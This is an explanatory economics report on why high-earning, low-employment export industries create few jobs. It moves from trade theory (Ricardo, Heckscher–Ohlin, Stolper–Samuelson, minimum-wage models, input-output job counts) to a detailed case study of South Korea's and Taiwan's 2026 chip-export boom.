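# Export industries that earn much and employ few: comparative advantage, automation and the sharing of gains

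## Comparative advantage, value added and jobs

Some export industries, such as oil, mining, computer chips and drugs, earn a large part of a country's income with a small part of its workforce. Such an industry contributes its value added to the economy, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other firms. The industry pays this out as wages, profits and taxes. Because it has few workers, much of the money goes to people who don't work in it and may not live in the country. The number of jobs an export boom creates therefore depends a good deal on who gets the money and where they spend it. The standard theory of trade explains income and pay in such a country well, but offers surprisingly little on the number of jobs.

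### Why countries specialise

A country has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make each unit than its trading partner does. The English economist David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817.

In a simple example, two countries, North and South, make machines and grain with labour alone. In a year, one worker in North can make 8 machines or 4 tonnes of grain, and one worker in South can make 1 machine or 2 tonnes of grain. North is better at both. But North gives up half a tonne of grain for each machine it makes, while South gives up two tonnes, so North has the comparative advantage in machines and South has it in grain. If North moves 10 workers from grain to machines and South moves 60 from machines to grain, North makes 80 more machines and 40 fewer tonnes of grain, and South makes 60 fewer machines and 120 more tonnes. If they then swap 60 of North's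 machines for 60 tonnes of South's grain, North ends up with 20 extra machines and 20 extra tonnes, and South has as many machines as before and 60 extra tonnes, without anyone working longer.

Nobody became unemployed either, but only because the example assumes that each of the seventy people who changed industry moved directly from one job to another.

The example also doesn't explain why North is so good at machines. Two Swedish economists, Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin, proposed an answer in the early twentieth century. Suppose that all countries know the same techniques but have capital and labour in different proportions. Capital is cheap where it is plentiful, which favours capital-intensive goods, those that need a lot of machinery and plant per worker. So a country exports goods that make heavy use of its plentiful factor, and a country rich in capital will tend to export goods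 that take few workers to make.

The evidence for this is mixed. The economist Wassily Leontief tested it on American trade in 1953 and found that the United States had relatively labour-intensive exports, even though it was clearly rich in capital. Brecher and Yu (2021), in *Trade-Induced Reduction in Unemployment of a High-Wage Economy*, note that economists later found similar paradoxes for other countries, and that Daniel Trefler resolved the puzzle in 1993 by allowing for differences in technology between countries. An abundance of capital is therefore not enough to predict what a country will export.

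In 1941 Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson used the same model to work out who gains and who loses. If the price of the capital-intensive good rises relative to the other, the real return to capital rises and the real wage falls. Suppose capital accounts for two-thirds of the cost of a machine and one-third of the cost of cloth, labour accounts for the rest, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. If the price of machines rises by 10% and the price of cloth doesn't change, the return to capital must rise by 20% and the wage must fall by 10%. The cost of a machine then rises by two-thirds of 20% minus one-third of 10%, which is 10%, and the cost of cloth changes by one-third of 20% minus two-thirds of 10%, which is zero. The return to capital rises by more than the price of machines, a pattern Ronald Jones named the magnification effect.

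As cloth makers shrink, they let go of many workers and a little capital, while machine makers want a lot of capital and only a few workers. Capital therefore becomes scarce and labour abundant, and the wage falls until employers have hired everyone again. The winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The discussion of the American case covers whether anyone makes them do so.

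In these models, the economist fixes the number of people at work at the start, so all the adjustment falls on wages. The models can therefore predict which industries people will work in and what they will earn, but not how many jobs a trade boom will create. Any estimate of that number has to come from another source.

### When the wage cannot fall

Brecher (1974), in *Minimum Wage Rates and the Pure Theory of International Trade*, added a minimum wage to the Heckscher–Ohlin model. The minimum may be set by law, union agreement or custom. When the wage cannot fall any further, unemployment rises instead.

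In this argument, the floor fixes the wage, and the wage determines how much capital employers use per worker in each industry. The return to capital can still adjust, so all the capital stays in use. Employment in an industry is then its capital divided by its capital per worker. Suppose a country has 120 units of capital and 100 people who want to work, and that machines require 4 units of capital per worker and cloth requires 1. Before trade, 40 units of capital are in machines and employ 10 people, while 80 units are in cloth and employ 80, leaving 10 people out of work. When trade opens, the wage floor makes cloth expensive to produce, so the country shifts capital towards machines until 80 units there employ 20 people and 40 units in cloth employ 40. Employment in machines, the export industry, has doubled, but unemployment has risen from 10 people to 40.

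Welfare can fall too. As long as the country still makes both goods, the wage floor also fixes the return to capital and the relative price of the goods. National income is wages plus the return on capital, so it falls by the full pay of the 30 people who lost their jobs, and consumers get no lower prices to make up for it. If the country stops making cloth altogether, imported cloth may be cheaper than home-made cloth was, and that gain may or may not outweigh the lost income.

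Whether trade with poorer countries raises unemployment depends on which good the high-wage country exports. In their 2021 model, Brecher and Yu keep the wage floor but give the high-wage country a technical lead in the labour-intensive good, and trade then reduces unemployment. The floor must be high enough to bind and to exceed the foreign wage, but low enough not to cancel out the technical lead. Without that lead, the high-wage country loses jobs by trading. In a separate model where capital cannot move between industries, they found that trade with a low-wage country may also reduce unemployment.

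The 1974 version is the worrying one for a country whose strength is in chips or ore, but it assumes a fixed stock of capital, so every new chip plant takes its capital from a clothing mill. If foreigners pay for the plant, the mills keep their capital, and by the same arithmetic employment rises, if only slightly.

### One hundred workers

An export boom need not move anybody between industries at all. The price may simply go up.

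Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Five produce exports and add 30 in value. The other 95 serve the home market and add 1 each, so total value added is 125. Then the world price of the export rises, and the same five workers, making the same quantity, add 60. Total value added rises by 24%, to 155, but the number of export jobs stays at five. The industry was already running when it added only 30, so the extra 30 is an economic rent, meaning earnings above what it takes to keep capital and labour in their present use.

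The effect on jobs depends on where the 30 goes. Suppose residents spend 20 of it on local services such as meals, haircuts and building work, and there are idle people outside the original 100 who want jobs. Each new worker adds 1, so employers hire 20 of them. These workers then spend money too. If half of each new unit of income goes back into local services, later rounds add 10 jobs, then 5, and so on, and the total approaches 40.

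If there are no idle people to hire, the same 20 of extra spending goes to the same 95 workers, who cannot cut much more hair than before. Their prices and wages rise by about 21%, taking their total pay from 95 to 115. That pay buys more imports, so they share in the boom, but nobody new gets a job. A second export industry would have to match the higher wages without getting a higher price for its own product. This is the start of Dutch disease, the squeeze on other tradable industries that the Australian case examines.

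The last possibility is that none of the money reaches local shops, because foreign owners take the 30 out of the country or residents put it all into foreign assets. Employment stays at 100 and wages do not change, but recorded value added is still 155. Residents' income stays at 125 if the owners are foreign, whereas if the owners are residents, the country gains a claim on the rest of the world that it can spend in later years.

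| Where the gain goes (first round only) | People at work | Home-market value added | Total value added | Home-market wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 100 | 95 | 125 | 1.00 |
| Residents spend 20 locally, idle workers available | 120 | 115 | 175 | 1.00 |
| Residents spend 20 locally, no idle workers | 100 | 115 | 175 | 1.21 |
| Owners save it all in foreign assets or take it abroad | 100 | 95 | 155 | 1.00 |

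Total value added is 175 whether employment has risen by a fifth or not at all, so a finance minister who sees only the income figure cannot tell whether employment has risen.

The usual ratios, such as employment elasticity (the percentage growth in employment divided by the percentage growth in GDP), also need care. When residents spend locally and idle workers are available, employment grows by 20% and value added by 40%, which gives an elasticity of 0.5. But economists normally use GDP at constant prices, which excludes the rise in the export price. Output then grows only by the 20 extra services, or 16%, and the elasticity is 1.25. The higher export price improves the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, so the country can buy more without producing more.

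The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If all 100 workers earn 1 each, the labour share is 80% before the price rise. If the gain is then saved or sent abroad, the share falls to 65%, though nobody's pay has changed. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that wages are falling. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that wages can even rise as the share falls. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour of work, and automation that lowers the share can raise output per hour by more than enough to make up for it. The American labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and they estimate that its decline since 1954 accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages up to 2019. Their argument requires a competitive economy in which the decline comes from better technology or more capital. If firms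 lower the share through market power or by extracting rents, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall. An export windfall fits neither case very well. In the 100-worker economy, it lowers the labour share but leaves wages unchanged unless someone spends it at home.

### Counting the jobs behind exports

Published job figures for export industries come from another tradition, which starts from the accounts of who buys what from whom. It distinguishes direct jobs, in the export industry itself, from indirect jobs at its suppliers. Induced jobs are those that appear when people spend the income that the industry and its suppliers pay out. The standard formula gives the direct and indirect jobs together:

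L = l′(I − A)⁻¹x

- x is a column of final demand, in this case the exports of each industry, in millions of euros.
- A is a table of purchases. Each column belongs to one industry and holds what that industry buys from every domestic industry for each euro of its own output.
- I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse (I − A)⁻¹ bears Leontief's name and equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on: the exports themselves, the inputs for them, the inputs for those inputs, all the way down. Multiplied by x, it gives the total output that the exports require.
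- l′ is a row with the number of jobs per million euros of output in each industry. It turns output into L, the number of jobs.

If chip makers buy 40 cents of services for each euro of chips, and service firms buy 20 cents of services from one another for each euro of theirs, then €100 million of chip exports requires €40 million of services. Those services require another €8 million of services, then €1.6 million, and so on, for a total of €50 million. With 2 jobs per million euros in chips and 8 in services, that makes 200 direct and 400 indirect jobs, or 6 jobs per million euros of exports. This figure is an employment inducement coefficient, the number of direct and indirect jobs linked to a fixed amount of final demand. The Korean figures for chips take the same form.

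One indirect worker in services for every half a worker in chips may look contrived, but European drug makers show almost exactly that pattern. According to Eurostat's *Employment and value added using FIGARO data* (2026), pharmaceutical exports from the EU supported 341,400 jobs in the industry in 2024 and 663,600 in other industries. Wholesalers had 71,900 of those, and a group made up of law, accounting and consulting firms and head offices had 58,300. All together they came to 0.46% of EU employment. (FIGARO is a set of tables that link 64 industries across the EU and its main trading partners.)

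The balance is different for all exports to countries outside the EU taken together. Eurostat's *Employment content in EU exports* (2024) attributes 47% of the jobs these exports supported in 2021 to the exporting industry itself, 34% to other industries in the same country and 19% to other member states. Eurostat captures the cross-border share by using a Leontief inverse for the EU as a whole, which counts jobs at a Polish parts maker when a German firm exports the finished product. German exports supported the employment of 211,000 people in Poland this way.

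The formula leaves out three things, all of them large for industries with high earnings and few workers. It omits induced jobs, though in the 100-worker economy every new job came from people spending the export income. It also omits displaced jobs. If an engineer leaves a car plant for a chip plant, the formula counts the new job as supported by chip exports but doesn't subtract the vacancy at the car plant. Careful authors therefore describe such jobs as "supported" rather than "created", the word politicians use.

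Finally, the formula omits price changes. Before the boom, the 100-worker economy had 5 export jobs for 30 of export value. With the new value of 60 and the old coefficient, the formula gives 10 export jobs, although there are still only 5. Statisticians avoid this error by recalculating the coefficients each year, but then jobs per unit of exports fall by half in the boom year even though no machine replaced anyone. Any long series of jobs per billion therefore mixes the effects of automation and inflation, and readers cannot tell how much each contributes.

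### More jobs, fewer per billion

That caution applies to the best-known figures on the subject. The Joint Research Centre's *More crucial than ever* (2021), a brief from the European Commission's in-house science service, found that exports to the rest of the world supported almost 38 million EU jobs in 2019, up from 27 million in 2010. Their share of all employment rose from almost 14% to 18%. Cernat, in *Trade, Jobs and Technological Change*, combines several editions of the Commission's work to cover a longer period. Exports supported 18.5 million jobs in 1995, so the number doubled by 2019, while the value of exports quadrupled. Each billion euros of exports supported over 24,000 jobs in 1995 and about 12,000 in 2019.

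Jobs per billion dollars of exports fell more steeply in the United States, and the total number of export jobs hardly grew. In *Jobs Supported by Exports 2023*, KurtzFreilich and Rasmussen (2026) of the US Department of Commerce count 9.4 million export jobs in 1999 and 9.8 million in 2023, with a peak of 11.4 million in 2013. Over the same period, jobs per billion dollars fell from 10,814 to 3,894 overall and from 12,773 to 4,554 in services. They attribute such changes to productivity, export prices and the mix of products. In 2023 a 2.3% rise in productivity lowered the ratio while a 1.5% fall in export prices raised it, and it ended the year slightly lower.

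Cernat calls labour-saving technology "clearly an important driver" of the European decline but does not estimate how much of the decline it explains. Newer Eurostat figures allow a rough check, though they measure something slightly different, the jobs and value added that depend on final buyers outside the EU, and should not be joined to the Commission's series. Cyprus Mail's *EU employment tied to foreign trade hits record 31.6 million* (2026) reports that these jobs rose from 22.6 million in 2010 to 31.6 million in 2024, while the associated value added rose from €1.3 trillion to €2.8 trillion. Jobs per billion euros of value added therefore fell by about 35%, from about 17,400 to 11,300.

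But the same report also gives each figure as a share of the EU total: 11.5% of jobs and 13.3% of value added in 2010, then 14.4% and 17.2% in 2024. These figures imply that the ratio for the whole economy fell by about 33%, so nearly all of the decline since 2010 reflects inflation and productivity growth across the economy. Value added per worker in jobs that depend on exports rose from 16% above the EU average to 19% above it. This small change gives little support to the idea that European exporters as a group have been shedding labour faster than the rest of the economy, though single industries and countries may have done so.

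Estimates of the share of jobs that exports support are less reliable than the trends in those estimates. The Joint Research Centre estimates that exports outside the EU supported 58% of all employment in Ireland in 2019, while Eurostat, using different tables, estimates 27% for 2021. A gap of that size comes from the data and methods, since people would have noticed if Ireland had lost half its export jobs in two years.

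### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1821, Ricardo, the economist most associated with free trade, added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter considers whether an industry can earn as much as before with fewer workers, and it retracts his earlier opinion that machines were good for every class. He had reasoned that if stocking makers needed fewer workers, the capital that had employed those workers would still exist and its owners would invest it elsewhere, while workers would enjoy cheaper stockings.

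Ricardo wrote that his mistake was to suppose that when a society's net income grows, its gross income grows too. Net income here means what remains after replacing the capital spent, including wages. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, explains it simply as profit and rent. Gross income is the whole product, and wages come out of it.

In the example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and implements and £13,000 is in food and necessaries that he pays out as wages over the year. His workers produce £15,000 of food and necessaries. He puts back £13,000 for next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a profit of 10%. One year he has half the men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the food. He is as rich as before, with £7,000 in buildings and implements, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in food. But he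 can pay wages only with the food, so the fund for hiring has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500, and well over half the men are out of work.

From then on, the smaller workforce and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the £5,500 and yield the £2,000. The gross product has halved, but the capitalist has no reason to mind because he lives on the net product, which is unchanged. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurts them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

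The example proves only that the outcome is possible, which is all Ricardo said he wanted to prove. It depends on output falling and on an employer who can hire only from the stock in his barn, whereas a modern firm would borrow. Ricardo also gave a case that is closer to today's export industries, because total output can rise in it. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that the food for 50 of them would bring in more if he fed it to horses, so he buys the horses. The 50 men must then look for work in manufacturing or as servants, unless his income grows enough for him to keep them too.

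Ricardo saw ways back to full employment that resemble the spending side of the 100-worker economy. Cheaper goods let the owner save more, and he can use the new savings to hire more workers. He also employs many more people if he spends his income on servants than if he spends it on carriages and fine furniture.

He did not want the state to hold machines back. He argued that capital unable to earn its best return at home would go abroad and employ nobody at home. A country that refused machinery while its neighbours adopted it would still export, but on worse terms. It might exchange goods that took two days' labour to make for goods that took one.

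## South Korea and Taiwan: chip exports and employment

South Korean firms exported $121.6 billion of goods in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Chips made up more than half of the total. Korea specialises in memory chips, which hold the data that processors work on. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the main kind of memory chip, and the builders of AI data centres want more of it than they can get. Taiwan also supplies the AI boom. Its largest company, TSMC, manufactures processors that firms such as Nvidia design, and other Taiwanese companies assemble servers around them.

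South Korea's chip exports rose by 264.9% in November to $62.98 billion, or 51.8% of all exports, according to trade ministry figures reported in 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. Exports of everything else rose by 35% overall, though cars were one of only three products among the main twenty to decline. Other accounts give much smaller shares for chips, mostly because the share has risen so fast. AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, puts it at 24.4% for 2025 in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), and Herald Business reported that it was above 40% by May 2026. *Trapped in K-shaped economy* (2026), a Korea Times column from that summer, put it at "almost 20 percent", which was already well out of date.

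Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). The forecast for South Korea is 3.8%, more than three times the previous year's growth.

### Price and volume

Most of the growth in South Korea's export revenue in 2026 came from higher prices. The state-run Korea Development Institute (KDI, 2026) expects export volume to rise by 10.3% in 2026. AMRO's figures imply that exports were worth about $711 billion in 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026 they were worth $1,052 billion, 48% more than in all of 2025, and if December only matches November, the rise for the year will be 65%. The average dollar price of Korean exports must therefore have risen by about half. This comparison is rough because KDI includes services and the customs figures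 do not, but services could hardly explain so large a gap.

A standard 16-gigabit memory chip sold for $45 in July and $51 in November. Makers had switched some of their capacity to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI processors use, which left less for ordinary DRAM.

*반도체만 호황…"일자리 창출 효과 선박·자동차보다 낮아* (임, 2026) describes work by Kim Hyun-tae of the Korea Institute of Finance that looked at the chip industry separately. In the second quarter of 2026, value added in chip-related industries was 260.7% higher than a year earlier at current prices, but their output was only 4.9% above its long-run trend. In the memory boom of 2017, value added had risen by 34.5%. The Korean boom is thus a large version of the one in the 100-worker economy.

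### One worker in 170

In 2024, before most of the price rise, chipmaking accounted for 16.7% of value added in Korean manufacturing and 5% of its employment, according to a Bank of Korea survey reported in The Korea Times' *Chipmaking accounts for over 10% of Korea's manufacturing output in 2024* (2026). The average chip worker therefore added 3.3 times as much value as the average manufacturing worker.

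Newspapers more often give the employment share as 4%, but they disagree on whether that means 4% of manufacturing jobs or of all jobs. An analysis of official employment statistics in Herald Business shows that chip jobs are about 4% of manufacturing employment, and that manufacturing employs 14.7% of Korean workers. Chipmakers therefore employ about 170,000 people, or 0.6% of everyone at work. Asia Business Daily's *Employment Hit Hard by Middle East Risks... Even Semiconductors Couldn't Save Jobs* gives the share as 4% of total employment, which would be nearly 1.2 million people, or more than a quarter of everyone in Korean manufacturing. But Samsung and SK hynix together employ 165,000, including some who make phones and refrigerators.

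If South Korea's chipmakers took on a fifth more people in a single year, which would be extraordinary, total employment in the country would rise by only about 0.1%. Any large effect on jobs therefore had to come through their suppliers, or through people and governments spending the money the industry earned.

South Korea's chip industry is hiring, but not many beginners. It had a record number of employees in the first quarter of 2026, about 15% more than eight years earlier, but it filled fewer than 30,000 jobs with new hires, down from 37,000 in the same quarter of 2018 (이, 2026, *‘초호황’ 속 반도체 일자리 8년 새 15% 늘었지만…신규채용 규모는 22% 감소*). Fewer people are probably leaving because the industry now pays so well. Advertisements for newcomers rose by 47% in the first half of 2026 but still made up only 12.2% of listings, according to the recruitment site JobKorea in Financial News' *Semiconductor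 Boom?* (2026).

### Jobs per billion won

The employment inducement coefficient includes jobs at suppliers. In 2023, each billion won of demand for chips (about $700,000) supported 2.4 direct and indirect jobs, compared with an average of 4.85 for manufacturing, according to the Korea Times column. The Korea Institute of Finance gives 5.3 for cars, 5.9 for ships and 8.2 for the whole economy, where services raise the average.

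A Bank of Korea study of AI-related exports found that suppliers explain much of the difference. A billion won of these exports supports 1.0 job at the exporters and 1.5 at their suppliers, 홍 (2026) reports in *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다*. The average for indirect jobs in five major export industries is 3.2, and car exports support 4.3. Korean chipmakers buy much of what they need abroad, and the share of their inputs made in Korea fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024. Suppliers in Korea gain 18.2 won of value added from every 100 won of AI-related exports, about half the average for the major export industries.

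The coefficient of 2.4 jobs per billion won is sound for 2023 but useless for 2026. Monthly chip exports grew by about $46 billion between November 2025 and November 2026, which is equivalent to 768 trillion won a year at 1,400 won to the dollar. At 2.4 jobs per billion won, that increase would support another 1.8 million jobs, but employment in the entire Korean economy grew by only 139,000 in the year to October.

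The error comes from prices, as it did in the 100-worker example, and 2023 is an especially poor base because it was a slump year, when chips sold for little more than they cost to make. Value added rose from 18.9% of the value of the industry's output in 2023 to 50.3% in 2024, according to the Bank of Korea tables in 홍 (2026), *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락*. The coefficient for the whole economy fell from 8.2 to 7.8 over the same period. For exports alone, it fell from 5.4 to 5.0, according to Edaily's *반도체 덕에 수출 비중 ↑…취업유발 5.4명→5.0명* (2026). Higher chip prices explain part of both declines.

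### The accounts of 282 companies

Leaders Index, a Korean corporate research firm, counted employees instead of using coefficients. It compared sales, operating profit and staff at 282 of the country's 500 largest companies between 2023 and 2025. Operating profit rose by 81%, from 153 trillion to 278 trillion won, and sales rose by 11%. The number of employees rose by 2,858, or 0.2%, from 1,299,333 to 1,302,191. The title of Financial News' *Operating profit surged 2,740%, but why aren't semiconductor companies hiring more?* (2026) refers to the electronics companies in the sample, which earned about three-quarters of the extra profit and added 1,727 people, or 0.6%.

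The 2,740% rise in electronics profits is measured from a low base, again because of the slump. Profits rose by 95 trillion won, so the companies must have earned only about 3.5 trillion between them in 2023.

The 0.6% figure, however, understates job growth at the chipmakers. Samsung added 4,077 people, more than any other company in the study, and SK hynix added 2,484. But LG Display, which makes screens, cut 3,361 jobs, the parts maker LG Innotek cut 1,601, and LG Electronics cut 967. Together, the three LG companies cut about 90% as many jobs as the two chipmakers added. The chipmakers' staff still grew much more slowly than their income. The Bank of Korea found that over a longer period, from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, their combined sales multiplied by 3.2 while their staff grew by 6%.

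For each extra trillion won of profit, electronics companies added 18 jobs, while companies in shipbuilding, machinery and defence added 1,387. (Financial News gives these as jobs per 100 billion won, but the totals in the same article show that it should be a trillion.) Jobs per unit of profit is an odd measure, though, because companies don't hire in order to have more staff per won earned. Leaders Index concluded that companies hire when sales rise, largely regardless of profit. That doesn't fit electronics, where sales rose by 34% and employment barely moved. It would fit better if Leaders Index could remove price rises from the sales figures.

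The study also leaves out most suppliers, and a few large companies can greatly affect its total. KT, a telecoms company, cut 5,036 jobs while its profit rose by half. The other 281 companies together added nearly 7,900 people, but KT's cuts reduced the overall gain to 2,858.

### Where the money stopped

A modern chip plant costs $15 billion to $25 billion, according to AMRO, and machines do most of the work inside it. When the price of memory rises, the plant runs as before and earns more. A company that wants to produce more has to build another plant, which takes years, and then needs few people to run it.

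That explains the lack of hiring at the chipmakers, but not why their income created so few jobs elsewhere, since the owners and employees could have spent it on restaurants, houses and childcare. *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'* (홍, 2026) describes a Bank of Korea note that puts the exceptional value added from the boom at 576 trillion won, about a quarter of the value added of all Korean companies. Employees receive 55 trillion won of this as pay, and nearly all the rest is operating surplus. After companies pay dividends and taxes, 57% of the total stays with them, 31% goes to the government and 7% to households. The companies will invest 19% of their part in 2026 and keep 81% in cash and deposits.

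Korea is therefore close to the last row of the 100-worker table for now. The government's 31% may still reach more people, depending on how it uses the tax revenue. The later case on the citizen dividend examines this.

Households also spend less of their 7% than they would of an ordinary pay rise, because it goes largely to well-paid technology workers, who lose more of it to income tax and treat a bonus as a one-off. The Bank of Korea expects average bonuses for 2026 results to reach 570 million won (about $400,000) per employee at SK hynix and 510 million won in Samsung's chip division. In The Korea Times' *Million-dollar bonuses, shuttered shops* (2026), one Samsung worker said the prospect of 700 million won had been enough to justify buying a home, while a Seoul restaurant owner whose sales had fallen by 20% to 30% had let two employees go.

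Kim, of the Korea Institute of Finance, estimates that when chip output rises one percentage point further above its trend, output in the rest of manufacturing rises by 0.13 points a quarter later. He found no clear effect on services. He also estimates that an expansion in chip output raises employment about a third as much as the same expansion in services would. KDI reports that real wages have grown slowly and that income from the boom has reached consumers only to a limited extent. It expects private consumption to grow by 1.8% in 2026, less than half as fast as GDP.

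Bank of Korea economists think much of this is delay. They expect dividends and bonuses to turn into consumption and investment eventually, and they argue that chip companies have more reason to invest now than Korean firms had in 2015 and 2016, when cheap oil raised their income but the world economy was weak. KDI also expects conditions to improve, with consumption growing by 2.4% in 2027. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the boom lasting long enough for companies to want the new plants. AMRO notes that memory prices have dropped by 40% to 60% in past downturns.

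### An elasticity of 0.11

In its November 2026 outlook, KDI forecasts that 120,000 more people will be in work in 2026 than in 2025, an increase of 0.42% from 28.769 million. With GDP growth of 3.8%, the employment elasticity is 0.11, meaning that employment grows by only 0.11% for each 1% of GDP growth.

Earlier estimates were higher. Bizhankook's *The Paradox of Semiconductor Growth* calculates 0.17 from the government's July forecasts. Financial News cites an estimate of 0.24 based on forecasts from KDI and the Bank of Korea, and KDI's May outlook (2026) gives the same number.

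| Forecast for 2026 | GDP growth | Additional workers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDI, May | 2.5% | 170,000 | 0.24 |
| Government, July | 3.0% | 150,000 | 0.17 |
| KDI, November | 3.8% | 120,000 | 0.11 |

Forecasters kept raising their growth forecasts and lowering their employment forecasts. But if KDI had changed only its growth forecast and kept its employment forecast at 170,000, the employment elasticity would still have dropped to 0.16. A good year for exports can halve a country's elasticity without any job losses.

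The elasticity varies widely from year to year. In Bizhankook's series, it was 0.13 in 2018, 1.03 in 2022, 0.27 in 2024 and 0.64 in 2025. It was highest in 2020, at 1.14, when the pandemic reduced both GDP and employment. Dividing one negative growth rate by the other gave a positive number that looks like strong job growth. An elasticity of 0.11 would be the lowest since at least 2018, but one year's figure is weak evidence of a lasting change.

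The rise in chip prices in 2026 will also distort the elasticity in 2027, because statisticians calculate real growth by weighting each industry's increase in volume by its recent share of the economy at current prices. The 100-worker example left this effect out. A 10% increase in an industry's output adds one percentage point to GDP growth if its share is 10%, and two if its share is 20%. The share of Korean IT manufacturing, which includes chips, rose from 9% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026. 홍 (2026) reports in *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑* that the Bank of Korea named this as one reason for raising its 2027 growth forecast from 2.9% to 4.1%. The bank's officials deny that the result is a statistical illusion, since chips really have become more valuable. But the price rise will make growth in 2027 look poorer in jobs, even if employers hire as many people as they would have otherwise.

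### Do chips cause jobless growth?

Employment in South Korea is growing, so "jobless growth", as Korean politicians and journalists often call all this, is not literally accurate. Xinhua's *S. Korea's job growth stays in 100,000 range for 4th month* (2026) reports that 29.18 million people were at work in October 2026, 139,000 more than a year earlier, and that unemployment was 2.0%. Among people aged 15 to 64, 70.4% had jobs, the highest share for any October since records began in 1989.

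Korea's working-age population is also shrinking. 김 (2026), in *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소*, reports that the number of residents aged 15 to 64 fell by 308,000 in the year to October. 房 (2026), in *AIと韓国労働市場の変化*, a presentation from the Korea Labor Institute, shows OECD projections in which Korea's working-age population shrinks faster between 2023 and 2060 than that of any other country listed, and argues that labour-saving AI is not necessarily bad news for such a country. An ageing country may be able to do little better than an elasticity that would be alarming in a young one.

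Still, the complaint has some basis in the kinds of jobs being added. Health and social welfare services added 249,000 workers in the year to October, while employment in the rest of the economy fell by 110,000. Much of the sector's growth comes from caring for an ageing population, and government job schemes support part of it. The work is also poorly paid. In 2025, 5.4% of workers in the sector earned at least 5 million won a month, compared with 24% in manufacturing (Kim 2026, *Manufacturing workers lead wage gains as health and welfare sector lags*).

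May was the worst month of the year for employment, but chips had little to do with it. Employment was 40,000 lower than a year earlier, the first such fall in 17 months, and manufacturing had lost 140,000 jobs. Bin Hyunjun, an official at the statistics ministry, blamed the war in the Middle East, which had raised oil prices and disrupted supplies of raw materials. Asia Business Daily reports that car makers suffered most. Manufacturing employment rose by 16,000 in September, its first rise since June 2024, but fell by 7,000 in October. Chips may even have added jobs, since employment insurance records cited in Financial News' *'Semiconductor Effect'* (2026) show 4,700 more workers in electronics and telecommunications in August than a year earlier. Makers of machinery and precision instruments added another 4,900, and a labour ministry official linked some of those to chip equipment. A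 category made up largely of shipbuilders added 7,600.

Young people have a stronger grievance. Employment among those aged 15 to 29 fell by 196,000 in the year to October. The number of people in that age group fell by 141,000, which, at the previous year's employment rate of 44.6%, accounts for about 63,000 of the lost jobs. The other 133,000, about two-thirds of the total, were lost because a smaller proportion of young people were in work. Those aged 20 to 24 did worst, with an employment rate 3.6 percentage points lower than a year before.

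But October was the 48th month in a row of falling youth employment, so the decline began in late 2022, when the memory chip market was heading into a slump, and the boom can't have started it. Bin attributes the decline to companies giving up their regular intakes of graduates and instead recruiting experienced workers as they need them.

Herald Business suggests that AI is taking over routine work and removing entry-level jobs, citing professional, scientific and technical services, which employed 89,000 fewer people in May than a year earlier. The official explanation for that fall is a weak market for start-ups and a downturn in architectural engineering. In October, there were 194,000 more people in professional occupations and 207,000 more office workers than a year earlier. These increases count against the AI explanation but don't rule it out, because occupations and industries don't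 match closely enough, and gains among older professionals could hide losses among beginners.

Even with unemployment at 2.0%, the labour market may also have problems, because that rate counts only people who are looking for work. A broader measure, which includes people who want a job or more hours, stood at 7.3% overall and 15.1% for young people. Demand for workers also seems to have begun weakening before the war. Vacancies fell from 0.29 per jobseeker at the peak in 2023 to 0.17 at the end of 2025 (OECD, 2026).

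The evidence suggests that chips have raised GDP a great deal and employment a little, while most of the job losses have other causes. The boom may have done some harm, because expensive memory raises costs for everyone who builds products with it, and KDI notes that higher chip prices are feeding into consumer prices. It is clearer that the money did not reach ordinary customers, because hotels and restaurants, which would have hired if it had, lost 137,000 jobs in the year to October.

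An earlier South Korean chip boom also created few jobs. Bloomberg's *Korean Chipmakers Generate Big Profits But Few New Jobs* (2017) reported that chip exports had risen by 56% in the first eleven months of that year, while the industry created only about 1% of new jobs in the first half. Economists at the time also complained that the boom did little for wages or domestic demand. This was five years before ChatGPT, so the weak link between chip income and jobs doesn't depend on recent AI replacing workers.

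### Taiwan's wider supply chain

Taiwan's chip exports should do more for employment than Korea's if imported parts and a narrow range of products hold back employment in Korea. When presenting the Bank of Korea's export study, the economist Lee In-ro said that Korea is strong in memory chips, while Taiwan is strong in chips of every kind and has its own design, manufacturing, packaging and testing firms. These firms can buy from one another what a Korean company would import. AMRO also presents Taiwan's dense network of suppliers as a model for Korea.

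The argument holds up on the number of jobs the industry already provides. Taiwan's chip sector employs around 300,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026). That is about 2.6% of all workers, over four times the Korean share. Manufacturing as a whole employs about a quarter of Taiwan's workforce.

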